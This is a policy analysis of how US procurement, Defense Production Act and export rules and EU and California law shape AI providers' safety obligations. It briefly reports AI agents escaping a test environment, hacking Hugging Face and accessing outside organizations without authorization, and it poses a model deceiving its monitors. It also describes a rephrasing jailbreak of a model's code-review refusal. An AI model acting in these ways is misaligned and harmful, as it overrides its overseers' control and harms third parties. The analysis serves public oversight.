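The Pentagon has some reasonable arguments for requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use". Elected officials, not company managers, make the law, and a commander can't easily plan around several vendors' policies that change every few months. But the term matters most where the law sets few limits. Agencies have bought data about Americans from commercial brokers without a warrant. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon can rewrite it,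 so a vendor that accepts the term is relying partly on rules that its customer controls.

Anthropic refused the term and the Pentagon excluded the company, but other providers accepted it. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) lists eight companies that signed agreements in May to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use": SpaceX (which owns the model developer xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

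OpenAI has explained its reservations in the most detail. When it announced an earlier agreement at the end of February, it said the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but not for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. It said the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits. OpenAI also kept control of its safety systems, supplied the models only through the cloud, and arranged for its cleared staff to stay involved.

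These reservations cover nearly the same subjects as Anthropic's two limits, but OpenAI tied its limit on weapons to existing law and policy, while Anthropic wanted a ban that applied regardless of what the law allowed. OpenAI's technical controls may matter more than the wording, because a company that runs the model in its own cloud has some chance of noticing a violation, whereas one with only a contract term would probably have to learn of it from the Pentagon or the press.

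### The GSA clause from March to October

GSA's March draft would have extended the Pentagon's approach to civilian contracts. It would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) notes that the license would have applied regardless of the vendor's commercial license terms, and even to a contractor that used another company's AI to do the work.

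The draft also barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", though it did not require a vendor to retrain a model or alter its weights. In many hosted models, a separate filter can block a prompt before it reaches the model, or the model can refuse because its developer trained it to. A vendor could have stopped the first kind of refusal by switching off the filter. The draft also prohibited the trained refusals, but it excused the vendor from the main way of removing them. The vendor and the agency could still have agreed to different license terms for a particular order.

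Industry objected, and GSA published a new draft in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two drafts point by point. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that the June draft let vendors exclude weights and trade secrets from the documents they must provide.

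| | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it covered | AI capabilities in general | Large language models that process government data, with exceptions for common products such as word processors |
| Permitted uses | "Any lawful Government purpose" | The purposes and scope of work in the contract |
| Refusals under vendor policy | Prohibited | No such prohibition |
| Foreign AI | Prohibited, including components | Maximize use of American-controlled models |
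| "Unbiased AI principles" | Make commercial efforts to comply | Ensure compliance |

GSA released the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its contracting rules that it can make before a formal rulemaking. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) gives October 19 as the effective date and reports that GSA planned to include the clause in a November 6 update to its main schedule contracts. The clause is therefore in force for new contracts, and contracting officers can decide whether to add it to existing ones. GSA can rescind the clause or make it permanent through rulemaking, which will include another comment period.

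The final clause overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service. This matters less than it would have in March, because a usage policy conflicts with the clause only if the clause requires something the policy forbids. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) does not report that the ban on refusals or the broad license was restored.

The duties that GSA kept are the parts useful for safety. The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, and may suspend use of a model at any time. A vendor must give notice within seven days of a material change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. The March draft had a similar notice duty alongside its ban on policy refusals, so a vendor that switched off a filter to comply with the ban might have had to report the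 change under the notice duty.

The final text drops most of the references to "unbiased AI principles" but still allows the government to test for "unsolicited ideological content". *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology as saying that an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor", though the final text leaves less room for this than earlier versions did.

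### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act is an exception to the rule that a contract normally requires two willing parties. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4511(a), the president can require that work on orders needed for national defense "shall take priority over performance under any other contract or order". To secure that priority, the president can also make a capable company accept an order it doesn't want. The same provision lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. A company that willfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, and the individuals responsible face up to a year in prison.

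The government usually uses the Act to get more of something, or to get it sooner. The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) describes a typical case from June, after the war with Iran had depleted American stocks of munitions such as interceptor missiles. AI providers also ration a scarce resource, their chips. If a provider had enough chips to serve either the Army or a group of banks, but not both, and the Army placed a priority order for the hosted service it already used, the provider would have to serve the Army first, which few lawyers would find surprising.

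In February, Hegseth threatened to use Anthropic's software without the company's agreement, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). The administration apparently dropped the idea and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk instead, so no court considered it.

The Center for American Progress objected that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to the military and the other treated it as essential. This is a good objection on policy grounds, because it would be odd to force an untrustworthy vendor to build software for weapons. It is weaker on logical grounds, because a product can be both valuable and unreliable, and an army has most reason to worry about a supplier it depends on.

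### Whether retraining is supply

Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that whether the government can use the Act to compel supply depends on what it demands. An order for the existing model on the vendor's existing terms is the easiest to defend. President Biden's use of the Act in 2023 to make AI companies report on their models makes it harder to argue that the Act doesn't reach AI at all, although a duty to report is much milder than a duty to supply.

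The law is less clear on an order for the same model without the usage policy. The government would argue that it wants a product the company already makes, and that the policy is only paperwork. The company would answer that it has never sold an unrestricted model, so the government is asking for something new. Commerce Department regulations give the company some support, because they let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", provided that the supplier treats other customers the same way. A usage policy that binds every customer looks like such a term. That would be harder to argue for a limit the company had negotiated for the Pentagon alone, and Anthropic had written a separate policy for its national security customers.

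Retraining the model to remove its refusals would be the most extreme demand, and the case against it is stronger. The regulations also let a supplier reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, and a model with different weights and behavior is hard to describe as the same item. The Act's definition of "services" does include the development of a critical technology item, which supports the government because retraining is a kind of development. Defense manufacturers also routinely adapt products to military specifications, but they have normally agreed to do so. Courts are also reluctant to read a large new power into general wording.

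The Act's history also favors the company. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) quotes an expert named Dodge, who says the government has never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or make it produce something it considers unsafe. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the allocation power has gone largely untested since the Korean War, so there are few precedents on either side. It adds that forcing a company to remove its safety features would itself be a drastic way of regulating AI.

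Some changes fall between dropping a policy and retraining. Without changing the model's weights, a provider could turn off an external filter in minutes or rewrite the standing instructions it gives the model before each conversation. A court might treat these as adjustments to an existing product, like removing a speed limiter from a truck. If so, the Act could reach much of a provider's safety system even if it didn't authorize retraining.

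An order to retrain a model would also be difficult to enforce. Section 4511(a) excludes employment contracts, so the government could bind the company but couldn't stop its engineers from resigning. Officials couldn't easily tell whether a disappointing model resulted from reluctance or from a hard technical problem.

### Safety duties that depend on a sale

Contract terms can do some things that export rules can't. GSA's clause took effect less than eight months after its first draft, without a new statute. GSA can also test the product as agencies use it. A vendor that wants another order has a reason to answer questions it isn't strictly required to answer.

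A vendor can avoid these duties by not selling to the federal government, even if it releases a dangerous model to the public. The duties also mostly concern the model a vendor sells, not a more capable one it is testing internally. The penalties are modest too. For orders terminated for cause, GSA capped the vendor's liability for the cost of removing its model at 25 percent of the order's value.

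The government's interests as a buyer also vary by agency. In October, while the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic was in force, GSA expanded its own agreement with the company. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that agencies will get 40 percent off usage of Claude models with no minimum purchase. GSA was thus promoting a product that the Pentagon had ordered its contractors to remove. Because agencies can conflict in this way, a provider can't base a stable safety policy on the government's preferences.

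Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill in October that would use the Pentagon's purchasing power more deliberately. According to Vincent, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to other conditions. They would have to report:

- their security practices, and who has access to their model weights and training;
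- national security incidents, such as theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery;
- material vulnerabilities and worrying model behavior within seven days of finding that the problem is material;
- past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted on its own without a prompt.

Companies would have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the regulations.

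The bill would fill much of the gap in the existing security clauses. It would require a provider to tell the Pentagon if someone stole base weights from a training cluster that held no defense information, which the provider might not have to do today. However, the bill's security guidance would be voluntary, so a provider with poor defenses would have to describe them but not improve them. The reports would go to the Pentagon rather than the public. Like the other pending bills, this one has until early January to become law.

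### The defense authorization bill

The annual defense authorization bill is more likely to pass, though Congress had not finished it by early December. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Industry groups were still lobbying for additions in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

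Section 803 of the House version of the FY2027 NDAA would limit the use of certain contract clauses for commercial products, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). That would help AI vendors keep their standard terms but could also make it harder for the Pentagon to impose new safety duties on them.

The other set favors the government. Both versions would make "government purpose rights" the default. These rights generally let the government use and modify what it receives and share it with other contractors for government work, but not for commercial purposes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) objects that this presumption would cover all deliverables and that a contractor could overcome it only with "clear and convincing evidence". The Chamber represents companies that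 would lose bargaining power, but its concern is real for AI providers. Field points out that the Senate's version is narrower and leaves open how the rights would apply to commercial suppliers further down the supply chain.

The default would probably have little effect on a provider that sells only hosted access, because the provider delivers answers and keeps the weights. But a provider that installs a model on a classified network may be delivering the weights. If the final law covers weights, the Pentagon could give the model to another contractor and have that contractor train it to stop refusing requests, without having to argue that the Defense Production Act compels the original provider to retrain it.

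## What each classification would change about safety obligations

Providers of the most advanced models already have safety duties under civilian law, whether or not they export anything or sell to a government. The main ones come from the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. An export listing or an arms designation would add further duties and, in a few places, interfere with the existing ones.

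### The civilian baseline in December 2026

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Article 55* requires providers to test these models, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. Providers must also report serious incidents and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

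According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets out how to meet these duties. A signatory assesses a model's risks in full before releasing it in the Union. By the release date, it normally sends the Commission's AI Office a report with the results and either the findings of outside evaluators or the reason it used none. It has two days to report that its model helped cause a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of the model's weights, 10 to report a death and 15 to report other serious harm.

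*Safety and Security Framework* (2025) lists security measures that include encrypting unreleased weights, limiting unmonitored staff access to them and guarding against insiders. A provider does not have to apply these measures to a model that is less capable than some open-weight model, much as ECCN 4E091 stopped controlling closed models once an open one had matched them.

The AI Office began enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can demand information, request access to a model and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *Article 93* also lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that describes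 the office's planned staff as too small for this work.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One difficulty is that the Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 covers risks from a model's development.

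California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), relies more on public disclosure. Developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short transparency report with each new model. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights, but the law sets no minimum level of protection. These large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally.

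Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The definition of such an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. The same is true of losing control of a model, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, a provider that had signed the European Code would have five days to report the theft to the EU but might never have to report it to California.

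New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same subjects, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach as letting companies design their own risk management while the government checks their claims. The report concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information on serious incidents. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

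### Whether military sales are a way out

According to AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), the AI Act does not apply to AI systems that companies sell or armies use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A large defense contract would therefore probably not take a provider's model out of the Act if the model also has civilian uses.

The EU AI Act's military exemption covers only systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. Under Recital 24, a system that a company sells for both military and civilian purposes stays within the Act. If the French army uses a public chatbot to plan an operation, the army's use falls outside the Act, but the provider must still meet its duties for the product it sells to everyone else.

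The exclusion also covers only AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a targeting tool. It doesn't mention the general-purpose models inside them, and the duties in Article 55 apply to the model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that obligations can apply to both models and systems. If a company in Lyon trains a model and supplies it only to the French army, the Act, read literally, excludes the army's targeting tool but not the model it runs on. The company would still have the better argument that its model is excluded, because the same article leaves national security powers to the member states, and it would be odd if the EU could recall a model that only an army uses.

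An American provider doesn't need the exclusion for a version it sells only to the Pentagon for use in the United States, because that version never reaches the European market.

A military system can also come back under the Act if it is put to civilian use. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify says in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* that even brief use is enough. Police work counts as civilian here, so if an intelligence agency lends its system to detectives for a murder case, the Act covers that use. Legal scholars on Verfassungsblog warn that national security and ordinary public security are hard to tell apart in practice.

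California's law has no military exclusion, but its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A provider therefore doesn't have to assess the risks of the Pentagon lawfully using its model in a strike, but it does have to consider what thieves could do with it. Even a company whose only customer was the Pentagon would have to publish a transparency report, with redactions where national security required them.

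### One provider under six classifications

Suppose a California company has a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. It has 300 researchers, 100 of them foreign nationals, and hosts the model for customers in 100 countries. It also sells the Pentagon a version tuned on performance data from a radar on the Munitions List. The model is above both the European and Californian thresholds, and the company earns more than $500 million a year, so it has all the duties described above. The table shows what each classification would add.

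| Classification | Securing weights | Testing before release | Limiting users or uses | Reporting incidents | Disclosing risks publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed dual-use item | Security conditions on copies abroad | Nothing | Licenses for some countries and possibly foreign staff | Voluntary disclosure of export violations | Nothing |
| Defense article | Foreigners need approval for access, even at home | Nothing, and foreign testers need approval | Approval for foreign users and for help with weapons | Mandatory for transfers to China and similar countries | Publishing technical data needs approval |
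| Licensed operator (hypothetical) | Whatever the license requires | Possible for each new ability | Temporary limits, including at home | Within seven days, if copied from the satellite rule | Nothing unless Congress adds it |
| Covered frontier model | High-security setting during review | Voluntary government review, up to 30 days | Trusted partners go first | No known duty | Tests and threshold are secret |
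| Excluded supplier | Nothing | Nothing | Pentagon systems and contract work are closed to it | Nothing | Nothing, and openness can hurt |
| Ordinary contractor | Mainly weights that contain government data | Agencies may run their own tests | Whatever the contract allows | 72 hours for cyber incidents on defense contracts | Reports go to the customer |

A dual-use listing would mostly affect where the company keeps its weights. If BIS brought back an entry like 4E091, this model would be at three times the threshold. The company would then need BIS-approved security measures to store a copy in Frankfurt, but nothing new to store one in Oregon. Customers in the 100 countries could keep using the model online. The old entry exempted employees of American companies. Without that exemption, many of the 100 foreign researchers could need licenses to work on the weights.

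The arms regulations would probably cover only the radar version. The company would have to keep the foreign researchers away from it until the State Department approved them, which would improve security because fewer people could copy the file. If the department also designated the base model, the same rule would apply to the company's main product. Some of the foreign researchers might never get approval, and the company would need permission to serve most of its foreign customers, but it still wouldn't have to test the model.

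An operator's license could cover all five kinds of obligation because Congress could write it for AI. It would apply to the company's business in the United States as well as its exports, and the researchers' nationalities would matter only if Congress wrote that into the law. A law that copied the satellite rule would be much weaker, since that rule leaves most security decisions to the operator.

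The government's pre-release review depends mainly on how well the model can hack, and the figure of 3 × 10^26 is irrelevant to it. If the company took part, government experts could examine the model for up to 30 days and try attacks that the company's staff hadn't thought of. Outsiders can't tell whether the foreign researchers could keep working on the model during that time, because the framework is unpublished.

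Excluding the company as a supply chain risk adds no safety duty. The company would lose the sales of its radar version, and defense contractors would have to stop using its model on Pentagon work, but the public model would be as safe or dangerous as before. But the company would have a reason to train its next model to refuse fewer requests.

As an ordinary contractor, the company would have to protect the radar version and report breaches of the systems that hold it. It might also lose the ability to withdraw that version. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 5 on AI and national security. The memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no vendor can disable or degrade an AI system that military missions depend on, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. If the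 company discovered that its base model was deceiving its monitors, it could switch off the public version immediately, but it would have to persuade the Pentagon to stop using the radar version.

### Safety staff and foreign evaluators

Rules based on nationality are meant to keep hostile governments from getting models, but they can also exclude people who make the models safer. Under an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, a third of the researchers in the example would need a license to use the model they were studying. There are no public figures on how much safety work the June order interrupted.

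The clearer loss was among outside evaluators, because the order cut off access for Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute's earlier results suggest why that access mattered. Krikorian reports in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the institute's simulated cyberattack in two of ten tries, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. Ten tries are too few to rank the models, but the results showed that Anthropic's was not the only one with this ability, one of the main points in dispute in June.

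Defenders of nationality rules reasonably worry that a foreign government could threaten the family of a single employee with access to the weights to make that employee copy them. But citizenship is a crude test for insider risk, since Americans can be bribed. Limits on unmonitored access, like those in the European security measures, would address both risks because they apply to everyone.

Nationality rules don't have to exclude evaluators either. Since 2024 the ITAR have let American companies share many defense articles with approved users in Britain and Australia without a license, and the British institute might qualify as an approved user. An evaluator that only sends prompts to a public model needs no license if hosted access is not an export. But thorough testing often requires access to a version without safeguards or to the weights, and access to the weights is the most likely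 to count as an export.

So the harm depends mostly on whether officials write the exemptions in advance, which Lutnick did not do in June.

### Secrecy and public risk reports

Both civilian regimes allow redactions for national security. Under SB 53, a developer may cut material from its published documents to protect national security or to comply with federal law. It must explain the cuts as far as it can and keep the full text for five years. The European Code normally requires complete reports to the AI Office, but it allows redactions mandated by national security laws. American secrecy rules can therefore keep information from a European regulator as well as from the public.

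Suppose the NSA's classified tests find that the company's model can take over the control systems of a power grid. The company couldn't publish that finding or share it with the EU's AI Office. The office would then have to judge whether the model's risks were acceptable without knowing about this capability, unless its own tests also found it.

Secrecy also makes it hard to know what rules exist. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defense and national security out of its survey. It notes that governments often regulate AI in these areas through unpublished documents, so an outsider can't tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist. According to Krikorian, the Trump administration told its AI testing unit to stop publishing while it carried out the June order.

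Some of this secrecy protects people, because a report that explained exactly how to get around a model's safeguards would help attackers. SB 53 and the European Code both let companies leave such details out of what they publish. Government testers may also find more than a company would, because they know how real attacks on power grids work, so the model could be better tested even though the public knew less about it.

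The argument that secrecy weakens public reports is a convincing reading of the rules, but it isn't evidence that any provider has yet cut a report for this reason. Secrecy would do the least damage if the government kept its test methods secret and let companies publish the conclusions. Customers can benefit from learning that a model performed at an expert level without knowing how the NSA tested it.

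### Whether providers disclose less

Anthropic disclosed a great deal about Mythos, and much of what followed hurt its business. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) says the company announced the model's hacking abilities in April and at first gave access only to selected companies. It credits Mythos with prompting the administration's change of policy, including the June 2 order on pre-release review. Ten days later, Commerce restricted both Mythos and Fable 5 because of a flaw that Amazon had reported. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, describes a simple technique for exploiting the flaw. When Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems, researchers told it to "fix this code" instead.

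Other companies could conclude that revealing less is safer. The D.C. Circuit gave them another reason in September, when it relied on Anthropic's published account of its training to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion.

There is some evidence against this. Two days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders. OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 in August, after the government had delayed one of its releases. However, supporting a rule that also binds competitors harms a company much less than publishing an alarming test result about its own product.

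According to Bot Mutiny, the AI Office sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. This suggests the companies were holding something back, but they could have had many reasons, including lawsuits. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, argues that companies' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats. If that is an old habit, fear of export controls didn't cause it. Comparing the same companies' reports from before and after June would better test whether that fear affects their reporting.

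Providers have an incentive to say less, but the law limits how they can act on it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The easiest response would be to test less thoroughly for dangerous abilities, since a company can't disclose a result it never obtained. Outsiders may also say less. For example, a customer who finds a flaw might hesitate to report it to the government after seeing that one report can shut down a product for everyone, including the customer who made the report.

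### The case for the stricter regimes

Supporters of export and arms controls can reply that civilian law requires companies to produce documents, while these regimes can stop a model. Commerce took two models offline in one evening. No California official could have done that under SB 53, and Moses notes that the state's law sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points out that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had long wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. It accepts that such a power may be necessary but calls this version arbitrary, because officials had no agreed threshold or formal testing process.

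Since August, some civilian law has had this power too. After the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the AI Office prefers to talk with a provider first, and a recall would apply only in the European Union. In the example, the Commission could cut off customers in at most 27 of the 100 countries, while Commerce could cut off every customer outside the United States if a court accepted its theory that hosted access is an export.

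Another advantage of the American regimes is the threat of prison, which executives may take more seriously than a fine. But the European fines could be larger. A fine of 3 percent of annual turnover would be $600 million for a provider with a turnover of $20 billion, more than twice the $252.5 million penalty that BIS imposed over chip equipment.

The claim about weight security is weaker, because export penalties don't clearly apply to a company whose weights are stolen because it stored them carelessly in California. The arms regulations support it better because they control foreigners' access within the United States, but they probably wouldn't cover the base model. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires adequate protection for any systemic-risk model on the EU market and for the infrastructure that runs it, with no exception for data centers in California.
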